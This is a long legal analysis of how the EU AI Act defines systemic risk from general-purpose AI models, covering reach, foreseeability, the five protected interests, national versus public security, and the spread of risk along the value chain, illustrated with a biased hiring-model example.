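The definition doesn't specify a number of users, so a provider can use a different count for each harm. It should count the people exposed to that harm. If the model might manipulate people in conversation, the relevant count is the roughly 17 million who talk to it. If it might make unfair credit decisions, the provider should look at the 25 million who never talk to it. An outage could affect all 42 million people and the 300 businesses.

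### Can reach be a risk without any harm?

Article 3(2) defines risk in terms of harm, and wide use is not in itself a harm. A model that gives 42 million people accurate train times may have a large impact on the market, but that impact is not itself a risk. Reach alone therefore cannot amount to a systemic risk, and can only make some harm larger or more likely.

The words "due to their reach" add to what Article 3(65) separately says about negative effects. Those effects have to concern one of the five listed interests, while reach can also cover damage that is mainly commercial. If a model in bookkeeping software misapplies a tax rule and costs each small firm €500, the total is €500,000 for 1,000 firms and €500 million for a million firms. Nobody's health or safety need suffer in either case. The second loss could plausibly count as a significant market impact due to reach, though the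 risk would still have to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

Ordinary competition should not count as harm for this purpose. Human translators are worse off if they lose customers to a model that translates well, but if every rival's lost sales counted as harm, any successful product would be a risk. The Act does not define harm, so a court would have to decide which losses count.

Reach can affect the probability of harm as well as its size. If one user in 10 million is willing and able to use a model for a serious attack, the chance of having at least one such user is about 18% with 2 million users and over 98% with 42 million. This calculation assumes that attackers are a random sample of the public, which they probably aren't, because a determined attacker will look for the most useful model, even if it has only 5,000 other users. The number of users is therefore a better guide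 to harm from ordinary use than to harm from deliberate misuse.

### Future users and other companies' users

Recital 111 suggests that future reach can count, as future market impact can. The tools for assessing high-impact capabilities can take into account how a model "will be placed on the market" and the number of users "it may affect". In its FAQ, the European Commission also treats passing 10^25 FLOP as a sign that a model "could" significantly affect the market because of its reach. This can only be a prediction, since training compute doesn't itself bring in customers.

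Expected reach is also the sensible measure if risk is about probability. A new model that is about to go into an app with 100 million users has a large expected reach the day before launch, even though it has no users yet. A start-up with no customers could reasonably forecast a much lower reach and revise the forecast if its model became popular.

A low forecast may not help the start-up much if the definition applies to frontier models as a class. A risk that is systemic because those models are widely used would then be systemic for the start-up's frontier model too, even if that model had only 5,000 users.

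## Which negative effects count, and how foreseeable must they be?

Under Article 3(65), a significant market impact can result from a model's reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, fundamental rights, public security or society as a whole. A provider therefore has to know which future harms count as reasonably foreseeable and what each of these five interests covers.

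"Actual" effects are harms that have already happened. They are the easier case, although someone still has to trace the harm to the model and show that it meets the rest of the definition. Hacker and colleagues mention a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely connected to child murder. The harm to him was serious, but they doubt that such a case is a systemic risk if it remains exceptional.

### What a competent provider should expect

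The Act doesn't define "reasonably foreseeable". Lawyers normally treat the phrase as an objective test, under which a danger is foreseeable if a competent provider should have expected it, even if the actual provider didn't. A company therefore can't make a danger unforeseeable by refusing to test for it. The standard is fairly demanding, even for a start-up, because a competent provider here means one able to build one of the world's most advanced models.

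The nearest definition is that of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in Article 3(13) of the EU AI Act. It covers uses that go against a system's intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The definition doesn't help much, because it explains foreseeable misuse in terms of foreseeable behaviour. It also applies to AI systems, not models.

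The concept comes from product safety law, which explains it more fully. The Commission proposed new machinery rules on the same day as the AI Act, and EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021) reproduces their definition of the same term. Under that definition, misuse is reasonably foreseeable if it may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". For example, some people will reach into a running wood chipper to clear a blockage, even though they shouldn't, so the manufacturer has to design for that.

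The Commission's Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022), describes foreseeable use more narrowly. It refers to "lawful and readily predictable" behaviour and tells manufacturers to put themselves in the position of the average user.

Counting only harms from average users or lawful use would not suit Article 3(65). The average user of a language model doesn't want to make a nerve agent, and anyone who does is breaking the law. If providers could ignore criminals and unusual users, the definition would leave out most of the risks from weapons and cyberattacks.

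The 2026 amendments to the AI Act confirm that criminal use can be reasonably foreseeable. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus, bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for other purposes if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards are inadequate. Providers must also consider foreseeable attempts to get around those safeguards.

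The Omnibus limits this part of the ban to outcomes that don't require "significant technical modification" of the system, but Article 3(65) has no such limit. If a company publishes a model's weights and experts know that a few hours of retraining will remove its safeguards, the company should expect somebody to do it.

Article 3(65) is also broader than the definition of misuse because it refers to effects, whatever their cause. A model can cause foreseeable harm when people use it as the provider intended, or when it acts in a way nobody asked for.

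The Digital Services Act refers to "foreseeable" negative effects, without the AI Act's qualifier "reasonably". In theory, this could require platforms to consider any harm that someone with unlimited time and money could have predicted, while the AI Act requires only a reasonable effort. The practical difference is probably small, because a court is unlikely to fine a platform for missing a harm that no sensible company would have noticed.

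### Unlikely catastrophes

A harm can be reasonably foreseeable without being likely. Suppose a dam faces a 0.1% chance each year of a flood that would destroy it. The chance of such a flood in the next 50 years is only about 5%, but an engineer who ignored it could not reasonably claim that it was unforeseeable.

The Act's definition of risk supports reading "reasonably foreseeable" to include unlikely harms, because it lets extreme severity offset a low probability. If the phrase meant "likely", improbable catastrophes would be excluded before anyone had considered their severity.

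Rare behaviour becomes predictable when enough people use a product. If one user in a million tries something dangerous each year, a model's 100 million users will make about 100 attempts. The best argument against counting rare disasters as foreseeable is that product law deals with "readily predictable" behaviour, which suggests common mistakes. However, the AI Act doesn't use the word "readily".

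The European Commission's Code of Practice also treats unlikely harms as systemic risks. One of its sample risk estimates pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact. A provider makes such estimates only for risks it has already identified as systemic, so a low probability can't have excluded them.

There still has to be a lower limit, or providers would have to assess every harm anyone could imagine. The EU courts set a useful one in *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), which upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. The Council feared that the antibiotic would make human infections harder to treat, though the science was incomplete. The court held that authorities may act before they have conclusive proof, but not on a purely hypothetical risk that the available science doesn't support.

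That case was about when public authorities may restrict a product, not about what a company must foresee. If anything, the bar should be lower under Article 3(65), because when a risk is foreseeable, the provider has to assess it and, where necessary, reduce it, but the model isn't banned.

### Which evidence is enough?

Suppose a provider wants to know whether its model could help someone poison a city's water supply. If the only evidence is a novel, the harm is speculative. It becomes reasonably foreseeable if water engineers describe a credible route and tests show that the model can complete the hardest step. If the police then stop someone who used a similar model to plan such an attack, the provider would find it very hard to deny that the harm is foreseeable.

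Incidents that cause no harm can be good evidence of risk. Under the Code, signatories must take "near misses", including those involving similar models, into account when they identify risks. Similarly, when the Commission decides which machines need stricter checks under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), it has to consider past injuries, accidents and serious "close calls".

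Evaluations matter most for new capabilities, which have no history of incidents. The Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour as well as tests for known dangers. A good result is weak reassurance if the testers didn't try hard to bring out what the model can do.

Forecasts are more controversial because experts disagree so much about AI. The Code invokes the precautionary principle and has signatories extrapolate from current adoption rates and research trends. They also have to estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any of their existing models, and may use combined forecasts and surveys to do so.

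Relying on forecasts has some precedent. The Blue Guide tells makers of outdoor products to consider projections of the future climate and to revise outdated assumptions based on past weather. Similarly, an AI company shouldn't rely only on what past models did.

A forecast should still explain how the harm would come about. For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 documents and sorted the risks discussed in them into 13 categories, but expressly did not judge whether the risks were plausible. A provider should know about the dangers in their review, but a danger isn't reasonably foreseeable just because it appears there.

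Foreseeability can also change after release. A court should judge an assessment from March by what was known in March, but providers have to keep assessing risks throughout a model's life. If researchers publish a new way to bypass the model's safeguards in June, the provider can't rely on the March assessment in July.

### Public health

EU law uses "public health" in a narrow and a wide sense. Under the 2004 directive on citizens' free movement, a member state can restrict someone's entry on public health grounds only because of epidemic or other contagious diseases. A 2008 regulation on health statistics defines the term as "all elements related to health", including illness, disability, access to care and health spending. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, adopts that definition in a recital.

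The wide sense of "public health" fits the AI Act better. The narrow sense is meant to protect travellers from unjustified border controls, which have nothing to do with AI. The treaty article on public health also covers both mental and physical illness.

"Public" suggests the health of a population rather than of one patient, so the word excludes isolated cases, such as a model recommending a dangerous dose to one person. If the model makes the same mistake with thousands of patients, it harms public health, even without an epidemic.

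Negative effects on public health also include harm that involves no accident. For example, a very persuasive model could convince millions of parents not to vaccinate their children. The model would have worked as its user intended, and the harm might take years to appear.

### Safety

In EU product law, safety mainly means protecting people from injury. The 2023 General Product Safety Regulation defines a safe product as one that presents no risk, or only minimal and acceptable risks, under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. If dozens of chemical plants used the same model to control their valves and it made the same error in several of them, the resulting explosions would be a clear example of harm to safety.

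The definition covers negative effects on safety in general, not only on public safety. It repeats "public" before "security", so the "public" in "public health" doesn't carry over to "safety". An injury to one worker is therefore a negative effect on safety, though it would rarely have a significant impact on the Union market.

It is less clear whether safety includes property. The Act's definition of a "safety component" refers to the "health and safety of persons or property", which implies that property can be safe or unsafe. But its definition of a "serious incident" lists harm to property separately from harm to health, and the machinery regulation also mentions property separately.

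Physical damage from a dangerous event probably counts. If a model's error causes a fire that destroys 200 empty warehouses, most people would call that a safety failure. If the warehouses lost value because a model gave bad investment advice, that would be a financial loss rather than a safety matter.

The case for including the environment is weaker. The machinery regulation and the definition of a serious incident both mention the environment separately, and the definition of a safety component doesn't mention it. A chemical spill that threatens people affects their safety, but damage to a remote lake would have to count under another interest.

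### Fundamental rights

The natural source for fundamental rights is the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which Article 1(1) of the Act cites. The Charter protects life, privacy, personal data, free expression, non-discrimination, property and fair trials, among other rights, so harms to fundamental rights need not be physical. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act treats losses of privacy or autonomy as risks, unlike chemical safety law, which deals with physical harm, and that it sets no numerical thresholds for these losses.

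A provider could object that the Charter binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, but not private companies in general. The Court of Justice has made exceptions. In *Egenberger* (2018), it let a job applicant use the Charter's ban on religious discrimination in a claim against a private employer. Most Charter rights have no such clear effect between private parties.

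This objection shouldn't succeed, because Article 3(65) refers to "negative effects" on rights, not to violations. The definition of a serious incident is stricter on this point, because it requires a breach of a legal obligation that protects fundamental rights. A model that makes it easy to find out where journalists live has a negative effect on their privacy and freedom of expression, whether or not the provider has broken any law.

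One harm can affect several interests. Recital 11 of the Digital Omnibus describes AI systems that produce intimate images without consent as a severe risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, because they violate victims' dignity and privacy and can cause lasting psychological damage. The risk might still not be systemic, because models far behind the frontier can produce these images too.

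### Society as a whole

"Society as a whole" has no settled meaning in EU law. It could cover any serious harm outside the other four interests, or only damage to the way society functions.

The catch-all reading would make listing the four specific interests almost pointless, since any sufficiently large harm would count anyway. The phrase "as a whole" also suggests something more than many separate injuries. The reading does have some appeal in a law about a fast-changing technology, because nobody can list every possible harm in advance.

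Uuk and colleagues argue that subtle manipulation of political messages might change an election result without violating any individual's rights, a harm that the specific interests may not cover. They also cite research suggesting that fake online content reduces trust in general, even among people who haven't been harmed by a particular fake.

One test for harm to society as a whole is whether anything would still be wrong if every identifiable victim received full compensation. Suppose models make forged recordings so cheap and convincing that judges stop trusting recordings. The courts could compensate people who lost cases because of forgeries, but later crime victims would still struggle to prove what happened. The forgeries would have damaged the courts' ability to establish facts, which everyone relies on.

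The functional reading is about 75% likely to be right. It requires damage to something people share, such as courts, elections or reliable public information, but it doesn't require society to collapse or every person to suffer.

Public security, the fifth interest, needs separate treatment because it borders on national security, which the EU treaties leave to the member states. Not every language clearly distinguishes public security from safety, since German uses *Sicherheit* for both.

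### Democracy, the environment and the economy

Harm to democracy can count under Article 3(65) as harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, although the definition doesn't mention democracy. EduVerse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces Article 1(1), which refers to "fundamental rights enshrined in the Charter, including democracy", so an attack on an election can count as harm to fundamental rights. Counting it as harm to society as a whole is useful for national elections, because the Charter's specific voting rights cover only European and local ones.

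Article 1(1) also includes environmental protection among the Charter's fundamental rights. This slightly overstates the Charter, whose Article 37 requires the EU to integrate environmental protection into its policies but gives individuals no right to a clean environment. Still, the description is good evidence of what the Act means by fundamental rights. Pollution that makes people ill also affects public health.

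Hacker and colleagues conclude that AI's contribution to climate change is a systemic risk. They argue that the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water, especially "reasoning" models, which do more computation before they answer. They also cite work by the European Environment Agency and the European Central Bank on how environmental damage affects the economy.

This argument succeeds on the negative effects, but it is doubtful that the risk is specific to the model's capabilities. Electricity use comes from the computation behind a model, not from what the model can do. If engineers could run the same model on a tenth of the electricity, most of the harm would disappear but the model's capabilities would stay the same. The Act also separately requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. An environmental risk that comes from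 a capability, such as helping someone design an organism that destroys crops, fits the definition much better.

The economy isn't one of the five interests either, probably because the definition's reference to the Union market already covers it. Commercial losses can count as an impact on that market due to a model's reach. Economic damage can also harm society as a whole if it stops important institutions from working. A banking crisis that leaves millions unable to buy food would qualify, but lower profits in one industry would not.

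### How the Code expands the list

Appendix 1.1 of the Code turns the five interests into five types of risk, which it calls "distinct but in some cases overlapping". It then gives examples that signatories must draw on when they compile their first list of possible systemic risks. The Code doesn't sort the examples by type, so the table shows only where they seem to fit best.

| Type of risk | Examples from Appendix 1.1 |
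|---|---|
| Public health | public mental health |
| Safety | major accidents |
| Public security | critical sectors and infrastructure |
| Fundamental rights | freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination, privacy and personal data, child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images |
| Society as a whole | democratic processes, economic security, concentration of power |
| Several types | illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content |
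| No obvious type | the environment, non-human welfare |

Concentration of power is a good example of harm to society as a whole. If one company or government used AI to escape the control of courts, voters and competitors, years might pass before any particular person could show an injury.

Non-human welfare is the hardest example to reconcile with Article 3(65). The EU treaties recognise animals as sentient beings, but none of the five interests clearly includes them. The machinery regulation mentions domestic animals separately from people, which suggests that "safety" alone doesn't cover animals. Since the Code defers to Article 3(65) in cases of doubt, a provider could consider this example and reasonably decide that a risk to non-human welfare isn't systemic unless it also threatens people.

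Appendix 1.1 is only a starting point, since a risk on the provider's first list still has to meet the definition's other conditions. Signatories must describe this process in their report to the Commission's AI Office, so they can't just skip an awkward example.

Hacker and colleagues still worry that providers will neglect fundamental rights. Of the four risks that signatories must always treat as systemic, only harmful manipulation has much to do with rights. Providers judge for themselves whether to treat discrimination and privacy risks as systemic. Hacker and colleagues say the drafters disagreed about whether to focus on extreme dangers or give equal attention to harms that are already affecting people, and reached a compromise.

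Their concern is justified, because a company has an obvious interest in keeping its list of systemic risks short. But the compromise doesn't change the law. Article 3(65) treats fundamental rights the same way as public health and safety, so a risk to privacy that meets the other conditions is as much a systemic risk as the risk of an epidemic.

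## Does public security include national security?

Public security is one of the five interests in Article 3(65), so a provider has to consider whether its model could harm public security. But Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State", and the AI Act has its own exclusion for national security. A provider might therefore argue that an attack serious enough to threaten a state falls outside the Act. If that were right, Article 55 would not require providers to assess some of the worst harms a model could cause.

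This argument probably fails. The Act does not regulate what states do to protect themselves, but a threat to a state is different from the state's response to it.

### What Article 2(3) excludes

Under the first of Article 2(3)'s three parts, the EU AI Act "does not apply to areas outside the scope of Union law" and does not "in any event" affect the member states' competences concerning national security. This holds whatever type of entity a state entrusts with tasks related to those competences.

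The second part excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The third also excludes systems that are not supplied in the EU but whose output is used there exclusively for those purposes, such as an American system that produces target analysis for a European army.

The exclusion can cover one use of a system without covering another because of the words "where and in so far", as the EU AI Act's *Recital 24* explains. If an army lends its logistics system to a relief agency, the Act applies to the humanitarian use, and the agency must make sure the system complies. If a company sells a system for both military and civilian purposes, the Act applies to the company. The Act does not cover an army's use of a civilian system for defence.

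The recital's opening sentence leaves out the word "exclusively", but this doesn't widen the exclusion, because a later sentence on systems with mixed purposes rules out the wider reading.

The recital justifies the military exclusion by Article 4(2) and by the defence policy of the member states and the EU, which is subject to international law. It justifies the national security exclusion by Article 4(2) as well, and by the operational needs of national security work and the national rules that govern it. These are reasons for exempting the work of armies and intelligence services, not for ignoring the dangers that a commercial product creates for a state.

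### Does the exclusion cover models?

The second and third parts of Article 2(3) mention only AI systems, while systemic risk concerns models. By contrast, Article 2(1)(a) lists general-purpose AI models separately from systems, and the research exclusions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) refer to "AI systems or AI models". Read literally, the exclusion for military and national security purposes therefore does not remove a provider's duties for a model.

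The omission may be due to when the exclusion was first drafted. The Slovenian presidency's compromise text, which the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) examined in 2022, already excluded systems for military purposes. ECNL (2022) quoted the text's reason, which concerned defence policy and international law, and Recital 24 repeats it almost unchanged. Under the Slovenian text, general-purpose AI systems would not by themselves have been subject to the Act, so the presidency had little reason to exempt models separately.

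Negotiators had time to add models to the national security exception in Article 2(3). Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), dates the paragraph to the final stages of the trilogues, when the text already had rules for models. The 2026 amendments changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but not this one.

The literal reading is probably correct for the second and third parts, but the gap is smaller than it looks because the first part isn't limited to systems. If applying the Act to a model would interfere with a state's competence over national security, the first part protects that competence even without mentioning models.

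The gap matters for companies that sell to governments. Suppose a company builds a general-purpose model into a system for a defence ministry and sells the same model to banks. The ministry's system is excluded, but the company still has its duties for the model. The European Commission takes a similar approach to AI agents on its AI Act Service Desk. An agent is a system that usually contains a general-purpose model, so the rules for systems and for models can both apply.

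### How the Court separates the two ideas

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has described both kinds of security, and its descriptions overlap a great deal.

The CJEU's main account of public security is in *Land Baden-Württemberg v Panagiotis Tsakouridis* (2010). Tsakouridis was a Greek citizen, born in Germany. A German court had sentenced him to six and a half years in prison for dealing drugs as part of a gang, and the authorities wanted to expel him. Because he had lived in Germany for so long, they may have needed "imperative grounds of public security" to do so. A court in Stuttgart held that they had none, since he did not threaten the state's existence or the survival of its population.

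The Court of Justice took a wider view. It held that public security covers both internal and external security, and that organised drug dealing could become serious enough to threaten the physical security of much of the population. It left the German courts to decide whether this man's case met the test.

The EU's Court of Justice defined national security on 6 October 2020 in *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies keep data about their customers' communications (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *CJEU Joined Cases C-511/18, C-512/18 and C-520/18 / Judgment*, 2020). On the same day, the Court used the same definition in *Privacy International*, a case about British intelligence agencies that collected such data in bulk.

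| | National security | Public security |
|---|---|---|
| Main judgments | *La Quadrature du Net*, *Privacy International* | *Tsakouridis* |
| What it protects | the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests | institutions, essential public services, the population's survival, foreign relations, military interests |
| Example | terrorism | organised drug dealing, if serious enough |
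| Seriousness | able to seriously destabilise a country's basic structures | can include lesser threats |

Almost everything that falls under national security would also fall under public security. A terrorist attack that stopped a government from functioning would threaten both. The Court's list for public security includes military interests, which most people would consider part of national security.

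The Court still distinguishes national security from public security. In *La Quadrature du Net*, it said that threats to national security differ in their nature, seriousness and specific circumstances from the "general and permanent risk" of tensions or disturbances that affect public security. A state could therefore order companies to keep everyone's communications data for a limited time if it faced a serious threat to national security that was genuine and either present or foreseeable. It could order only targeted retention to fight serious crime or prevent serious threats to public security.

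The Verfassungsblog article points out that developers can't apply this distinction when they put a product on the market, because they can't tell in advance when a foreseeable threat will turn into a general one. That is a problem for a law that excludes systems by their purpose, but the distinction helps with Article 3(65). A provider assessing a new model is usually considering the continuing danger that someone will misuse it, rather than a particular plot. That danger is close to what the Court calls a general and permanent risk. If the police later discover a plan to use the model against a parliament next month, that plan becomes a matter of national security, but the provider's earlier assessment was still about public security.

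### What the AI Act means by the words

The AI Act uses the two terms separately. Recital 24 contrasts national security purposes, which are excluded from the Act, with "law enforcement or public security purposes", which are not. Article 78, on confidentiality, protects "public and national security interests". If public security already included national security, the word "national" in Article 78 would be unnecessary.

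The drafting history seems to support the same reading. The November 2023 draft of the definition mentioned "national security", and the draft eight days later replaced it with "public security". A provider could argue that the negotiators deliberately removed threats to the state from the definition.

The December draft took much of its vocabulary from the Digital Services Act, which refers to public security, and this better explains the change. The November draft also weakens the provider's argument, because the Council's presidency, which wrote it, evidently saw no contradiction between leaving national security to the member states and making companies assess risks to it.

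The Act uses "public security" and "national security" separately, which shows that they are different concepts, but they can still cover some of the same events. Recital 24 is about the purpose for which someone uses a system, and the police and an intelligence service can investigate the same bomb for different purposes. Article 3(65) is about harm, and a bomb in a railway station harms public security whichever of them investigates it.

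Public security in Article 3(65) therefore probably (about 85%) includes most threats to national security. If this were wrong, little would change for most large attacks, since they would also harm people's safety or society as a whole.

The answer matters more for espionage. For example, a model might identify a country's undercover officers by combining flight records, fitness data and old photographs. The harm to military interests would fit the description in *Tsakouridis*, and the officers' safety and privacy would be at risk too. But the damage would fall mainly on the state, and its effect on the Union market could be very hard to show, so this risk might fail the definition even on the wide reading of public security.

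### Can the EU regulate a threat to a state?

A government could make a serious case for keeping the Commission out of its security affairs. The Treaty ranks above the AI Act, and "sole responsibility" is strong language. To supervise how a provider deals with a threat to a country's power stations, the Commission has to judge how serious the threat is and how much protection is enough, and the Treaty leaves those judgments to the member state.

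Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If an army relied on that model to detect missiles, this could weaken the country's defences. The Commission might also lack the intelligence needed to understand the danger, and the state would have good reasons not to share it.

Article 55 puts duties on companies because of what they sell. It doesn't tell a state which threats to investigate, whom to spy on or how to guard its power stations. A state alone decides how to protect its parliament, but the EU can restrict the sale of chemicals that people use to make bombs, and has done so under its power to regulate the internal market.

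Firearms law is an even closer parallel. After the terrorist attacks of 2015, the EU tightened its rules on civilian guns, and the Czech Republic challenged them. It argued that their real aim was to prevent crime and terrorism, an area in which the EU may not harmonise national laws. The Court upheld the rules in *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (2019). The firearms directive regulates the civilian market but doesn't apply to weapons that the armed forces and police acquire under national law. The AI Act can regulate the civilian market for models in much the same way, without regulating the state's own models.

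The case law on national security also supports this reply. *Privacy International* established that a state can't make EU law inapplicable just by saying that a measure protects national security. States that restrict the privacy rights in EU communications law must respect proportionality and fundamental rights, according to the passage reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C-623/17 / Judgment*.

Two of the Court's Advocates General, who advise it on cases, applied the same idea to products and contracts this year. In one case, an Estonian telecoms company wanted to use Huawei equipment. In the CJEU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026), Tamara Ćapeta argued that a state may exclude such equipment on national security grounds, but only if the exclusion is proportionate. MediaLaws' *5G Infrastructure, National Security and EU Constitutionalism* explains that she relied on settled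 case law, under which Article 4(2) does not remove national security measures from the scope of EU law.

In the other case, Lithuania had excluded a car supplier and a railway supplier from public contracts. The CJEU's *L'exclusion des marchés publics pour des raisons de sécurité nationale* (2026) summarises Andrea Biondi's opinion that states alone assess their security needs but must respect EU law when they act in a field it governs. These opinions don't bind the Court.

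These cases are slightly less helpful than they seem, because they concern states that had to justify restricting companies or individuals under EU law. Under Article 55, the EU instead requires companies to guard against threats to states. The firearms judgment is therefore better authority.

The reply is also weaker against the missile example than against the general argument. The Commission would be regulating a product if it withdrew a model from the public, but it would be interfering with defence if it tried to stop an army from using a copy the army already had. Recital 24 supports this distinction because it preserves the ability of armies and security services to use systems that are otherwise within the Act.

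### A power grid attack

A company might sell the public a frontier model that can help attackers find and exploit flaws in a power grid's control systems. Electricity is an essential public service, so a serious attack would harm public security as *Tsakouridis* describes it. The attack might also threaten national security if it destabilised the country. The provider would still have to assess the risk if it met the definition's other conditions.

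Article 2(3) doesn't exempt the provider, because the company put the model on the market for general use. This is true even if the attackers are a foreign army. Their use of the model may be exclusively military, but the words "in so far" limit the exclusion to that use, so the company's public product doesn't become a military one. Otherwise, a provider could ignore the most dangerous attackers just because they belonged to a military.

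The state still decides how to respond. It can disconnect part of the grid, call in its intelligence service or retaliate, and the AI Act gives the Commission no power over these decisions.

### A model for the ministry and the public

If the company also licenses the model to a defence ministry, it keeps all its duties as a provider, because it sells the model for civilian purposes too. Even if the purpose-based exclusion covered models, the word "exclusively" would prevent it from applying here. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* likewise treats dual-use systems, but not purely military ones, as covered by the Act.

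A ministry doesn't have to follow the Act when it uses an AI model for defence. The model's provider probably doesn't have to assess the ministry's battle plans either, because the provider would be judging state action and couldn't get the information it needed.

The case is harder if the ministry wants a special version without safeguards, which it might use to get answers about explosives or malware. Verfassungsblog predicts that companies serving both markets will develop separate systems, one of which doesn't comply with the Act. But two systems can share the same underlying model. If criminals could steal the version without safeguards from the company's servers, the company should include that risk in its assessment, because it comes from how the company stores its own product. Preventing theft from the ministry's servers is mainly the state's responsibility.

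### A model for an intelligence service

A model built solely for an intelligence service should normally fall outside the Act, but the reason depends on who builds it. If the service trains the model itself and never supplies it to anyone else, nobody has placed it on the market. Under the Act, a model has a provider only if someone places it on the market, so nobody has the provider's duties in Article 55.

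The case of a private contractor is less clear. Selling a model to a single customer can count as placing it on the market, and the exclusion for national security purposes mentions only AI systems, not models. On their own, these provisions would put the contractor under the Commission's supervision. The contractor would have to rely on the first part of Article 2(3), which protects the state's competence regardless of what type of entity does the work. It would probably succeed, because the Commission could hardly evaluate a secret tool without interfering with the intelligence service that uses it.

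Vogiatzoglou reads *La Quadrature du Net* as leaving only purely governmental activity outside EU law, so exclusions like Article 2(3) arguably go too far when they cover private companies. This seems to read too much into the judgment, which stops states from using national security to escape EU rules that already apply to telecoms companies but doesn't oblige EU legislators to extend a new product law to every company that works for an intelligence agency. Other EU laws, such as those on data protection, may still apply to these companies.

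If the contractor later offers the model to the public, it becomes an ordinary provider and has to assess systemic risks. In Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that checking a military system only when it enters civilian markets is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how its developers collected the data and trained the models. The article also includes the reply that defence systems already have to meet procurement and certification standards.

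Those standards may make a system reliable for soldiers, but they offer little assurance about what millions of public users could do with it. The late start is less damaging for a model than Ajanovic suggests, because a provider can still test the model's capabilities before releasing it. Missing training records would make that assessment harder, and the contractor would have to deal with the problem before the public got access.

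## What does propagation at scale across the value chain add?

The last condition in Article 3(65), "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", is probably the easiest to meet. Article 3(63) already defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can be integrated into many downstream systems, so most of its flaws can spread to those systems. The condition still excludes some risks, but which ones depends partly on what has to spread.

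### What has to spread?

The English wording doesn't make clear whether the risk or its impact on the market must be able to spread across the value chain. In the Council of the European Union's French text, the risk must be able to spread, while the German text and the Code of Practice point to the impact.

Grammatically, the German clause could instead describe the negative effects, because its verb and *Folgen* ("effects") are both plural. But Ukrow (2025), in the German legal commentary *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)*, reads it as referring to the effects on the market.

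The choice matters for some risks:

| Example | The risk must spread | The market impact must spread | The negative effects must spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A biased model inside many hiring tools | passes | passes | passes |
| A model inside many products that can help someone start an epidemic | passes | doubtful | doubtful |
| A flaw in one payment company's custom version of a model, which stops thousands of shops from trading | fails | passes | doubtful |

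The epidemic is the hardest example. The illness would spread from person to person and the economic damage from industry to industry, but only the model's ability to help an attacker moves through the chain of AI products.

The language versions conflict here, so a court would look to the purpose of the rules. Article 55 requires providers to address risks before they cause harm, which favours the French version, where the risk is what must spread. The Code treats biological attacks as a systemic risk in every case even though it requires the market impact to spread, which is consistent only if "spread" is read very broadly. The French version doesn't need such a broad reading. It is therefore slightly more persuasive, perhaps by 60 to 40. A court could often avoid choosing, because a risk that enters many products can usually affect the market in many places too.

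### Who is in the value chain?

Recital 101 gives providers of general-purpose models "a particular role and responsibility along the AI value chain" because other companies build on their models. Article 25 sets out responsibilities along the chain for high-risk AI systems. For example, a company that puts its own name on another company's high-risk system can take over the provider's duties, and component suppliers must give the system's provider the information it needs.

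The "downstream provider" comes after the model's provider in the value chain. Article 3(68) of the EU AI Act defines it as the provider of an AI system that integrates a model. The model can be the company's own, so a developer that puts its model into its own chatbot is both the model's provider and a downstream provider. The chain can be longer, because Article 3(66) refers to integrating one AI system into another. Deployers come next, and they are the organisations and professionals who use the finished system.

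It is less clear whether the chain includes people who never use the system but suffer its effects, such as job applicants. The Act's definition of "operator" leaves them out. The European Commission's Code includes them by giving "stakeholders likely to be affected by the model" as an example of actors along the chain. The Code's approach suits Article 3(65) better, since these are often the people whose health or fundamental rights are harmed.

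The German text refers to the *gesamte* ("entire") value chain, while the English text has no equivalent word. Ukrow relies on this word to reject an approach he attributes to the legal scholar Christiane Wendehorst, which would consider only effects on individual levels of the chain. The disagreement probably matters little in practice, because a model flaw that harms someone at the end of the chain has normally passed through every level in between.

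### From a model to job applicants

Suppose a model has learned from its training data to rate people who graduated long ago as slightly less suitable for jobs. The flaw could reach applicants in four steps:

1. A software company connects its hiring tool to the model through an API. The tool sends each CV to the model and receives a score. The company can't inspect the model's training, and its test on a few dozen CVs doesn't reveal the bias.
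2. The company sells the tool to 400 employers. Each receives 250 applications a year, 50 of them from older people.
3. Without the flaw, each employer would shortlist 30% of its older applicants, or 15 people. With the flaw, it shortlists 24%, or 12 people. No single employer could distinguish this from chance.
4. Across all 400 employers, 1,200 older applicants a year miss out on an interview.

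A shared model also makes it more likely that every employer will reject the same applicant. If five employers each shortlist 30% of applicants and decide independently, an average applicant has about a 17% chance of being rejected by all five. If they all follow the same model's scores and make identical decisions, the chance is 70%. Real employers want different things, so the true figure would be between the two.

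One model's bias can spread to several industries. Hacker and colleagues describe a "monoculture effect", in which hundreds of applications depend on one model and its biased outputs distort hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time.

Any company in the chain could interrupt the spread. For example, the toolmaker could delete graduation dates before sending CVs to the model. But that would fix only its own tool, while the model's provider could fix the problem for everyone. This is a good reason to make the provider assess such risks, if they also meet the definition's other conditions.

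### Spread through products and spread among users

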